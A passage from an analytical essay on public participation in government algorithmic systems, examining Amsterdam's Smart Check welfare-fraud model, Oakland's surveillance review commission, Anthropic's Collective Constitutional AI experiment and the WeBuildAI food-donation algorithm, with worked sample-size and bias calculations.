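Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that official documents preserve the feedback that fits an institution's categories and filter out whatever would restrict the institution most, especially the demand not to use a system at all. They base this on a close reading of 22 documents about three American cases.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county's FAQ mentions six meetings about the project, but none of the documents list the families whose data the tool uses as participants. Critics object that the tool mistakes poverty for danger to children, but no official document treats this as a point about the tool's design. In Detroit, residents told the city council that the police were using racially biased facial recognition on a mostly Black population.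 The record shows that the council extended the contract despite their opposition, and its discussion did not address what they had said about race.

The invented log has the same weakness. If a claimant says "Don't score us at all", the log has no row for her objection because she is not proposing a change to version 3.2. The log needs a separate section for objections to the whole system, and the elected committee should have to answer them, since a developer has no authority to do so.

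Pandey and Saxena would probably call this better paperwork, and they doubt that it is enough while the institution alone decides what counts as an answer. They chose their cases to illustrate different versions of the problem, so the cases can't show how common it is, and another reader might interpret some passages differently. The cases do show that a city can have an orderly record of participation that leaves out the main objection.

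### "Participation-washing"

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of a wider problem, which they call "participation-washing", where involving people makes a project look fair without giving them any real influence. They give examples from international development, where powerful agencies have relied on the manufactured consent of local communities, and from urban design, where procedures for engaging residents often legitimise unjust plans. When cities require a workshop before they grant a permit, organisers may hold one for show and ignore what people say they need.

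The charge also covers work that people don't know they are doing. Someone who picks out pictures to prove she is human may be labelling data for an AI system without consent or pay. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to treat participation as work, with consent, compensation and a way to opt out. They also ask for consultations designed for each setting, long-term partnerships where justice is the aim, and a searchable database of failed participation.

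Their paper is a short critical essay and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Later figures from Kallina, Delgado and their colleagues show that the conditions for it are common, since most involvement comes late, happens once and doesn't extend to the system's purpose. Many organisers may have run out of time or money, as several researchers told Delgado and colleagues, so the figures don't prove that organisers wanted cover for a decision they had already made.

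One of those researchers defended imperfect involvement, saying that participation might mean only two hours, "but I would argue it's better than nothing". The researcher has a point. Suppose claimants spend two hours on the department's letter and, as a result, the department uses it to list the facts behind each flag. The 420 people a year who are wrongly flagged in the first benefits example could then find the mistake sooner, even though nobody had asked the claimants about the system itself.

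Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation may be worse than none, because it can exploit participants, strengthen those who already have power, or replace something more meaningful. The two hours spent on the letter would do harm if the department then told the committee that "claimants were involved in the design" and the committee dropped its own questions about wrongful flags. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) also see both promise and a risk of co-optation, and they recommend asking who mainly benefits from the exercise.

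The value of the workshop on the letter therefore depends partly on what the department says about it afterwards. Any report that mentions the workshop should state what participants were allowed to change, what they objected to, and what the department refused. (Amsterdam consulted a council representing welfare recipients and refused its main advice, as the next section describes.) A committee member can also ask what the department would have done differently if nobody had come. If it would have done nothing differently, the workshop should not count in the system's favour.

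### A date for stopping

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), too many US state leaders consider how to use AI before deciding whether to use it at all. A city can guard against this by setting the last date on which it can still stop cheaply and scheduling everything else backwards from it. If the contract let the city leave without penalty until 30 September, for instance, the trial would end in July, the panel would report in August, and the committee would vote in early September. If the panel reported in October instead, stopping would mean paying for two more years of a system the city didn't use, and few committees would agree to that.

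A date is of little use if nobody outside the department can make it reconsider. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to contest decisions collectively, to guard against those that are erroneous, exclusionary or arbitrary.

Oakland, California, has one of the stronger arrangements. Its city council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered a recommendation from a volunteer Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that gave residents real influence there:

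- The law provided for a binding refusal before any particular consultation began.
- The commission is independent of the police.
- The agency that wants the technology has to make the case for it.
- The agency has to account for its use every year.

Even so, they call Oakland only a partial success. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested. Detroit passed a similar law in 2021, but its exception for emergencies lets the police define the term. A reviewing body therefore needs paid staff, a right to see documents, and a definition of "emergency" written by someone other than the agency under review.

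### Should lay people have a veto?

Oakland's volunteers advise the elected council, which makes the decisions. Some critics of weak participation would give affected people the power to refuse a system outright. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the general trend towards involving more people more deeply in decisions about AI. He raises five objections, and one of his concerns is that more involvement could add another layer of bureaucracy.

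One problem with giving a lay panel a veto is that twelve volunteers can't speak for every claimant, let alone for taxpayers or for people who would get their money sooner if the system worked well. The panel might also reject a sound system because of a misunderstanding that an analyst could have cleared up in ten minutes. And if it blocks a useful system, voters can't remove its members as they could remove a councillor.

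Choosing members by lottery, or giving seats to trained representatives as Lenhart proposes, would partly answer the first objection, and a technical adviser would help with the second. The accountability objection is harder to answer. Defenders of a veto can point out that elected bodies don't always make these decisions, as when Detroit's police signed their first facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. But this is a better argument for requiring a council vote than for moving the decision elsewhere.

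A power to delay seems better than a veto, because a mistaken delay does limited harm. In the first benefits example, the system flags about 35 honest applicants and 15 faulty applications a month. A two-month delay would spare about 70 honest people an investigation and let through about 30 faulty applications that the system would have caught. If the panel has misjudged a good system, the city can tolerate that loss, but a mistaken veto could prolong it for years.

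The panel could have the right to delay a system once, for up to 60 days. The council would then have to vote in public and respond in writing to the panel's reasons for the delay. No study has compared this arrangement with a panel that can only advise or one that has a full veto, so the case for it rests on argument and on Oakland's mixed experience.

The right to delay should cover major updates as well as the first purchase. Mushkani's ledger includes "Capability Vouchers", which would let authorised community representatives pause a particular function, for instance when a new version fails a test that an earlier one passed. The vouchers work only where the organisation using the system controls it, technically or by contract. If the supplier runs the benefits system on its own servers, the city has to put the right to pause in the contract before signing.

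## Measuring whether the resulting system does less harm

A department can correct a system, log the correction and still hurt as many people as before. To find out whether the feedback helped, an evaluator has to use the same measure of harm to compare the system as first planned, the system after the feedback, and the process without AI.

Without the third, a bad purchase can look like a success. Suppose the first version wrongly flags 15% of sound applications and the revised version 10%. A third of the people who would have faced a needless investigation no longer do. But if caseworkers on their own wrongly flag only 8%, the city would do less harm by not using the system at all. If they wrongly flag 20%, even the first version was an improvement, and every month of delay led to more needless investigations.

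The evaluator also has to count the faulty applications each process catches. Late payments, debts and abandoned applications matter more to the applicant than the flag itself, so the evaluation should follow people for some months afterwards.

Evaluations of public systems in use are scarce, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes. This independent audit of a system at a public employment agency uses five years of real decisions and looks for disparities at each stage of recruitment. Checking every stage is sensible because unfairness can enter before or after the algorithm runs.

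### How many cases it takes

A trial with a hundred applications will rarely settle anything. A standard formula gives the number of sound applications needed in each arm of a trial (each group that goes through one of the processes):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits the trial to a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 15% to 10%. The three arms need about 2,040 sound applications in total. The imaginary city receives 10,000 applications a year, 97% of them sound, so it would have enough after eleven weeks.

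Detecting a smaller effect, or an effect within a subgroup, takes longer because it requires more applications. The city would need about 3,000 sound applications in each arm to detect a fall in wrongful flags from 15% to 12.5%. To detect a fall from 15% to 10% among applicants born abroad, it would need 3,400 in each arm if they make up a fifth of the total.

Changes in missed cases are the hardest to measure, because faulty applications are rare. If the first system caught two-thirds of them and the revised system catches half, the city needs about 130 faulty applications in each arm to detect the difference. That means about 4,400 applications per arm, or sixteen months' worth for all three arms. A trial can easily be large enough to detect a fall in wrongful flags but far too small to detect a rise in missed cases.

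Comparing two versions of a system needs fewer applications if both versions score the same ones and nobody acts on the first version's flags. Suppose the revision removes the flag from 7% of sound applications and adds one to another 2%. The net fall is still 5 percentage points, but about 280 sound applications are now enough, because the evaluator compares the two versions on each application. The city also avoids using a version on real people after a panel has found it faulty. This method works only for flags, because each applicant goes through only one process and nobody can observe the debts she would have had under the other.

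### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam collected more of this evidence than most cities do. In 2019, it began work on Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using interviews and material the city released to journalists, including several versions of the model.

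In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and a larger share of investigations would find wrongdoing. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

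The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The team left out gender and nationality, tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on welfare. Staff explained the system's purpose, data, bias analysis and effect on caseworkers' jobs, then took questions. Two more meetings followed. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, describes the council's input as valuable.

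In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it had three main concerns:

- The model used variables such as year of birth, and treating age as a sign of fraud is discriminatory.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities, which the council considered disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

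The council said in its letter that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That is plausible, since caseworkers sent about 7% of people for investigation and fewer than half of the investigations found anything.

The city accepted part of the advice. It removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and used fewer variables overall. But it refused to stop the project, and the council took no further part in it. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

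### Bias tests before the pilot

The team first tested the model properly in May 2022. They ran it on applications from the previous year, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

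The team then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which few cities do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The size of the model's bias depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
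| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those whose applications were sound | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared 1.3 times as badly as Dutch applicants. On the third, used in the sample-size example, they fared 1.7 times as badly. On the fourth, Dutch applicants fared worse.

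The second and third measures differ because of which applications counted as sound. The figures imply that officials judged 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this sample worth investigating, but only 47% of the Dutch ones, which left fewer sound non-Dutch applications to flag wrongly. The city admitted that these judgements were open to interpretation. If officials were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applications, some of the harm came from flags that were counted as correct.

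To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted more if the person had a Western nationality and less if the person had a non-Western one. For sound cases, the team did the reverse. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags on the city's measure. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

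Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the model on one characteristic could leave it unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Lighthouse Reports found a similar problem in that full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened the gap.

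The city went ahead. In *Researchworthiness*, its Algorithm Register entry for the system, it promised more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics and fewer needless investigations. It also said caseworkers would get training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was due to begin.

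### Two accounts of the pilot

During the spring and summer of 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with real consequences. (Accounts differ on the exact months.) They also differ on how it did:

| | Openresearch.amsterdam | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Finding applications worth investigating | Apparently better than the old method | Barely different from the old method |
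| Number of investigations | Not given | Higher than before |
| Wrongful flags | Fewer | Too many |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

The two accounts of wrongful flags can't both be right as they stand. If investigators looked into more people and were about as likely as before to find something, they must have investigated more innocent people. The city may have meant the share of flags that were wrong, since one of its stated goals for the pilot was a lower proportion of false positives. Suppose caseworkers had sent 100 people for investigation, 55 of them wrongly, and the model had sent 140, 74 of them wrongly. The share of mistakes would have fallen from 55% to 53%, but 19 more people would have been investigated needlessly.

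The journalists' version is more credible because they published their code and the aggregate results behind their analysis, while the city's version is a few sentences in an article about citizen participation. But data protection law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran the tests for them. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

Lighthouse Reports suggests a simple reason for the excess flags. More than half the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The threshold for a flag was therefore probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

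On bias, the two accounts may be compatible. The journalists reported the gap they found, and the city said it could not tell whether the model discriminated. Both statements are reasonable with so few cases. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (an invented figure) and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, a gap at least that wide in relative terms would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred.

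At the lower rates, the city would have needed applications from about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about twelve more months of testing, which might have been roughly enough.

Because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city could compare its results only with an earlier period, and more applications would not have fixed that. Staff checked applications after the model had flagged them, so their verdicts were not an independent comparison. The city could have randomly assigned half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model. With about 780 sound applications in each half, it would have had a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in wrongful flags, but not a difference between the sexes.

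In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot that "showed the algorithm contained enormous bias". The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city reported spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the Participation Council achieved

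The council's feedback changed the model, and the city documented the change, so this counts as uptake. Nobody has shown that the change reduced harm. The journalists obtained results for the model before and after reweighting, but neither they nor the city report a comparison between versions with and without the variables the council objected to. A feedback log with a line for the effect of each change would have required that comparison.

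The council also foresaw the main problem, discrimination. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that this possibility was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. The council foresaw it before the first bias test, when professional reviewers had approved the plan or were approving it. But it did not predict which groups would be affected, since it had named age and the biases that appeared concerned nationality, sex and parenthood.

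It is also hard to tell good judgement from general distrust here. Van der Vliet said, "We distrusted it from the start", and de Koning doubts that the council would ever have supported the project. Showing the council a sound proposal alongside Smart Check would have helped to distinguish the two.

The evidence that the Participation Council caused the stop is weak. The city had the council's advice in March 2022 and carried on for another 20 months. The pilot was the new development in that time, and the alderman gave discrimination as his reason for stopping. De Zwart had also advised the city to stop a few weeks before the decision. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that the elected council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council and led to the end of the project. However, the alderman had announced his decision months before the elected council endorsed it.

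The Participation Council probably had a smaller influence, in that its written objection made a bad result politically harder to excuse. If the pilot had gone well, though, the city would probably have kept the system. A right to delay the project would at least have forced a public vote in 2022, before the city spent another year and a half on it.

The Participation Council no longer exists. The municipality's decision, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), withdrew the ordinance that established it. The proposal to do so was dated 12 December 2023, weeks after the alderman stopped Smart Check, but there is no evidence that the two were connected.

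### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists published.

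The objection is fair, and van der Vliet partly agrees with it. When asked about discrimination in the old process, she said the council had always complained about it. But that doesn't mean the city should have kept the model. According to the journalists' figures, the model in the pilot had much the same biases as the caseworkers, led to more people being investigated and was hardly any better at finding faulty applications. If so, going back to the caseworkers probably spared some people a needless investigation. The city's disagreement with these figures matters a lot, because if the model wrongly flagged fewer people, as the city says, going back exposed some people to needless investigation.

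Neither account reports what happened to people's payments or debts. The projected 125 people saved from debt collection remained a projection.

The bias test on caseworkers may be the most useful thing the project produced. A city could run one without buying any AI, and a committee could reasonably ask for one before discussing a purchase.

### A chatbot trained on the public's rules

Amsterdam changed its model several times, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the public's contribution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of public input by training two language models that differed only in the rules they followed. The researchers came from the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

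Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles used to choose between possible answers. For the experiment, 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 principles online and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region. The researchers removed duplicates and principles that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.

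Software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers chose statements with high support in both groups rather than the most popular statements overall. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in both groups.

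About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution, with the same data and settings:

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (correct answers) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
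| School mathematics (correct answers) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two benefit applicants lied, to check whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public's model relied on stereotypes less often, and its ability hardly changed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents this "equivalent, or even superior" performance as a route to more democratic AI, but cautions that the method is a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority if the software recognises it as one of the two groups, but wheelchair users spread across both could still be outvoted.

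The last row shows what happened when people compared the models' answers directly. They judged the answers from the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly less harmful. (The paper's table labels the score "harmfulness", but in the text a higher score is better.) As such scores are usually read, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent in this respect. The public's model did better on an automated test of bias, but when people judged harm it did no better, and perhaps slightly worse.

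This is a properly controlled comparison of two constitutions, but it is weaker evidence about public participation because it tested only one constitution from the public and one from experts. A second group of experts, told to stress impartiality and disability, might have produced a model with the same low bias. The researchers also did not measure harm to anyone who used the models.

Participants also received no training. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without the screening had produced poor data despite attempts to explain the subject. This excluded the people trainers would most want to reach. For communities new to the technology, the researchers recommend more extensive education and more time to deliberate.

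The models date from 2023, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. *C3AI* (2025), which is about choosing and testing constitutional principles, pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it. A rule chosen by the public may therefore appear in the constitution without changing how the chatbot behaves. A repeat of the experiment should test whether the model follows each rule, and give a random half of the participants a course before they vote.

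### Sharing out donated food

An older project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), did compare an algorithm with the people it was meant to help. The project worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

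Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations together designed an algorithm for allocating donations. Each participant chose between two possible recipients at a time, or set weights for factors such as distance and local poverty. This produced 23 small models, each imitating one participant's choices (a married couple shared one). For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points by rank. With three candidates, the first gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. The total points determine the recommendation, and a member of staff makes the final decision.

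The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Staff | Algorithm | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 = all receive the same number of donations, 100 = one receives everything) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Typical poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% | Not given |
| Typical distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | Not given |

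The participants wanted to favour people in greater need, and their algorithm sent food to poorer areas without lengthening journeys. The comparison with random choice is useful because it shows that equality alone would have been easy to achieve.

However, the comparison did not include a version designed by engineers alone. An engineer might have matched these results in an afternoon by giving some weight to both distance and poverty, so the comparison is stronger evidence for using an algorithm than for designing one with the public. The test was also a simulation, and it did not account for volunteers failing to turn up or shelters running out of fridge space.

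The measure of inequality counts donations per organisation, but the participating organisations served between 20 and 500 people a month, so equal shares for the organisations could mean very unequal shares for the people who eat the food. Nobody measured whether those people went less hungry. They did not take part, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know where their food comes from and that the charity did not have their contact details.

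Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* describes a platform, now in use, that suggests recipients for donations partly by how long ago each last received one, and leaves the important decisions to people. The participants in Pittsburgh had used the same factor, but that is no evidence that their 23 models are still in use.

### Checking a claim of success

Claims about participation tend to become stronger as later papers repeat them. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a "Right to AI", under which communities would help govern the systems that affect them. They support the argument with a table of nine participatory projects and their outcomes. For a skin cancer diagnosis system designed with "patients, clinicians", the table lists the outcome as "Reduced diagnostic bias, enhanced trust".

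If that were right, it would be one of the few cases where participation demonstrably made a system less harmful. The original study, *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, describes three video workshops in which 35 experts, including doctors, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, discussed a prototype that explains how an AI system classifies pictures of skin lesions. No patient groups took part, but three of the experts presented the patients' view. One of them was a journalist who had been to dermatologists for his own research.

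The study also could not have measured a reduction in bias, because the prototype was in an early design phase and no clinical trials had taken place. The first result of the workshops was a new definition of the system's purpose. The team still planned to design, build and test a revised version, so there was not yet one to compare with the original prototype.

The workshops exposed a bias in the system. The training pictures contained no darker skin, and the study concludes that the system is not appropriate for people with darker skin. One group of experts added that melanoma is more often fatal among people of colour because doctors diagnose it later. This is valuable for a hospital to know before it buys such a system. But the pictures were still missing when the workshops ended, and patients with dark skin would have been no safer until somebody collected them or stopped the system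 from being used on these patients.

The table is generous to some projects but understates the results of others. It gives the outcome of the experiment with the two constitutions as "Exposed tensions in ethical frameworks", although Huang and colleagues reported low polarisation and broad agreement, and it leaves out the lower bias scores. For the food charity, it lists only a prototype, while the accompanying text correctly mentions a fairer distribution in a test on past data. Mushkani and colleagues' argument is about rights and doesn't depend on these entries. A city that wants to cite one of the nine projects as proof that participation works should first check what the original researchers measured and in which people.
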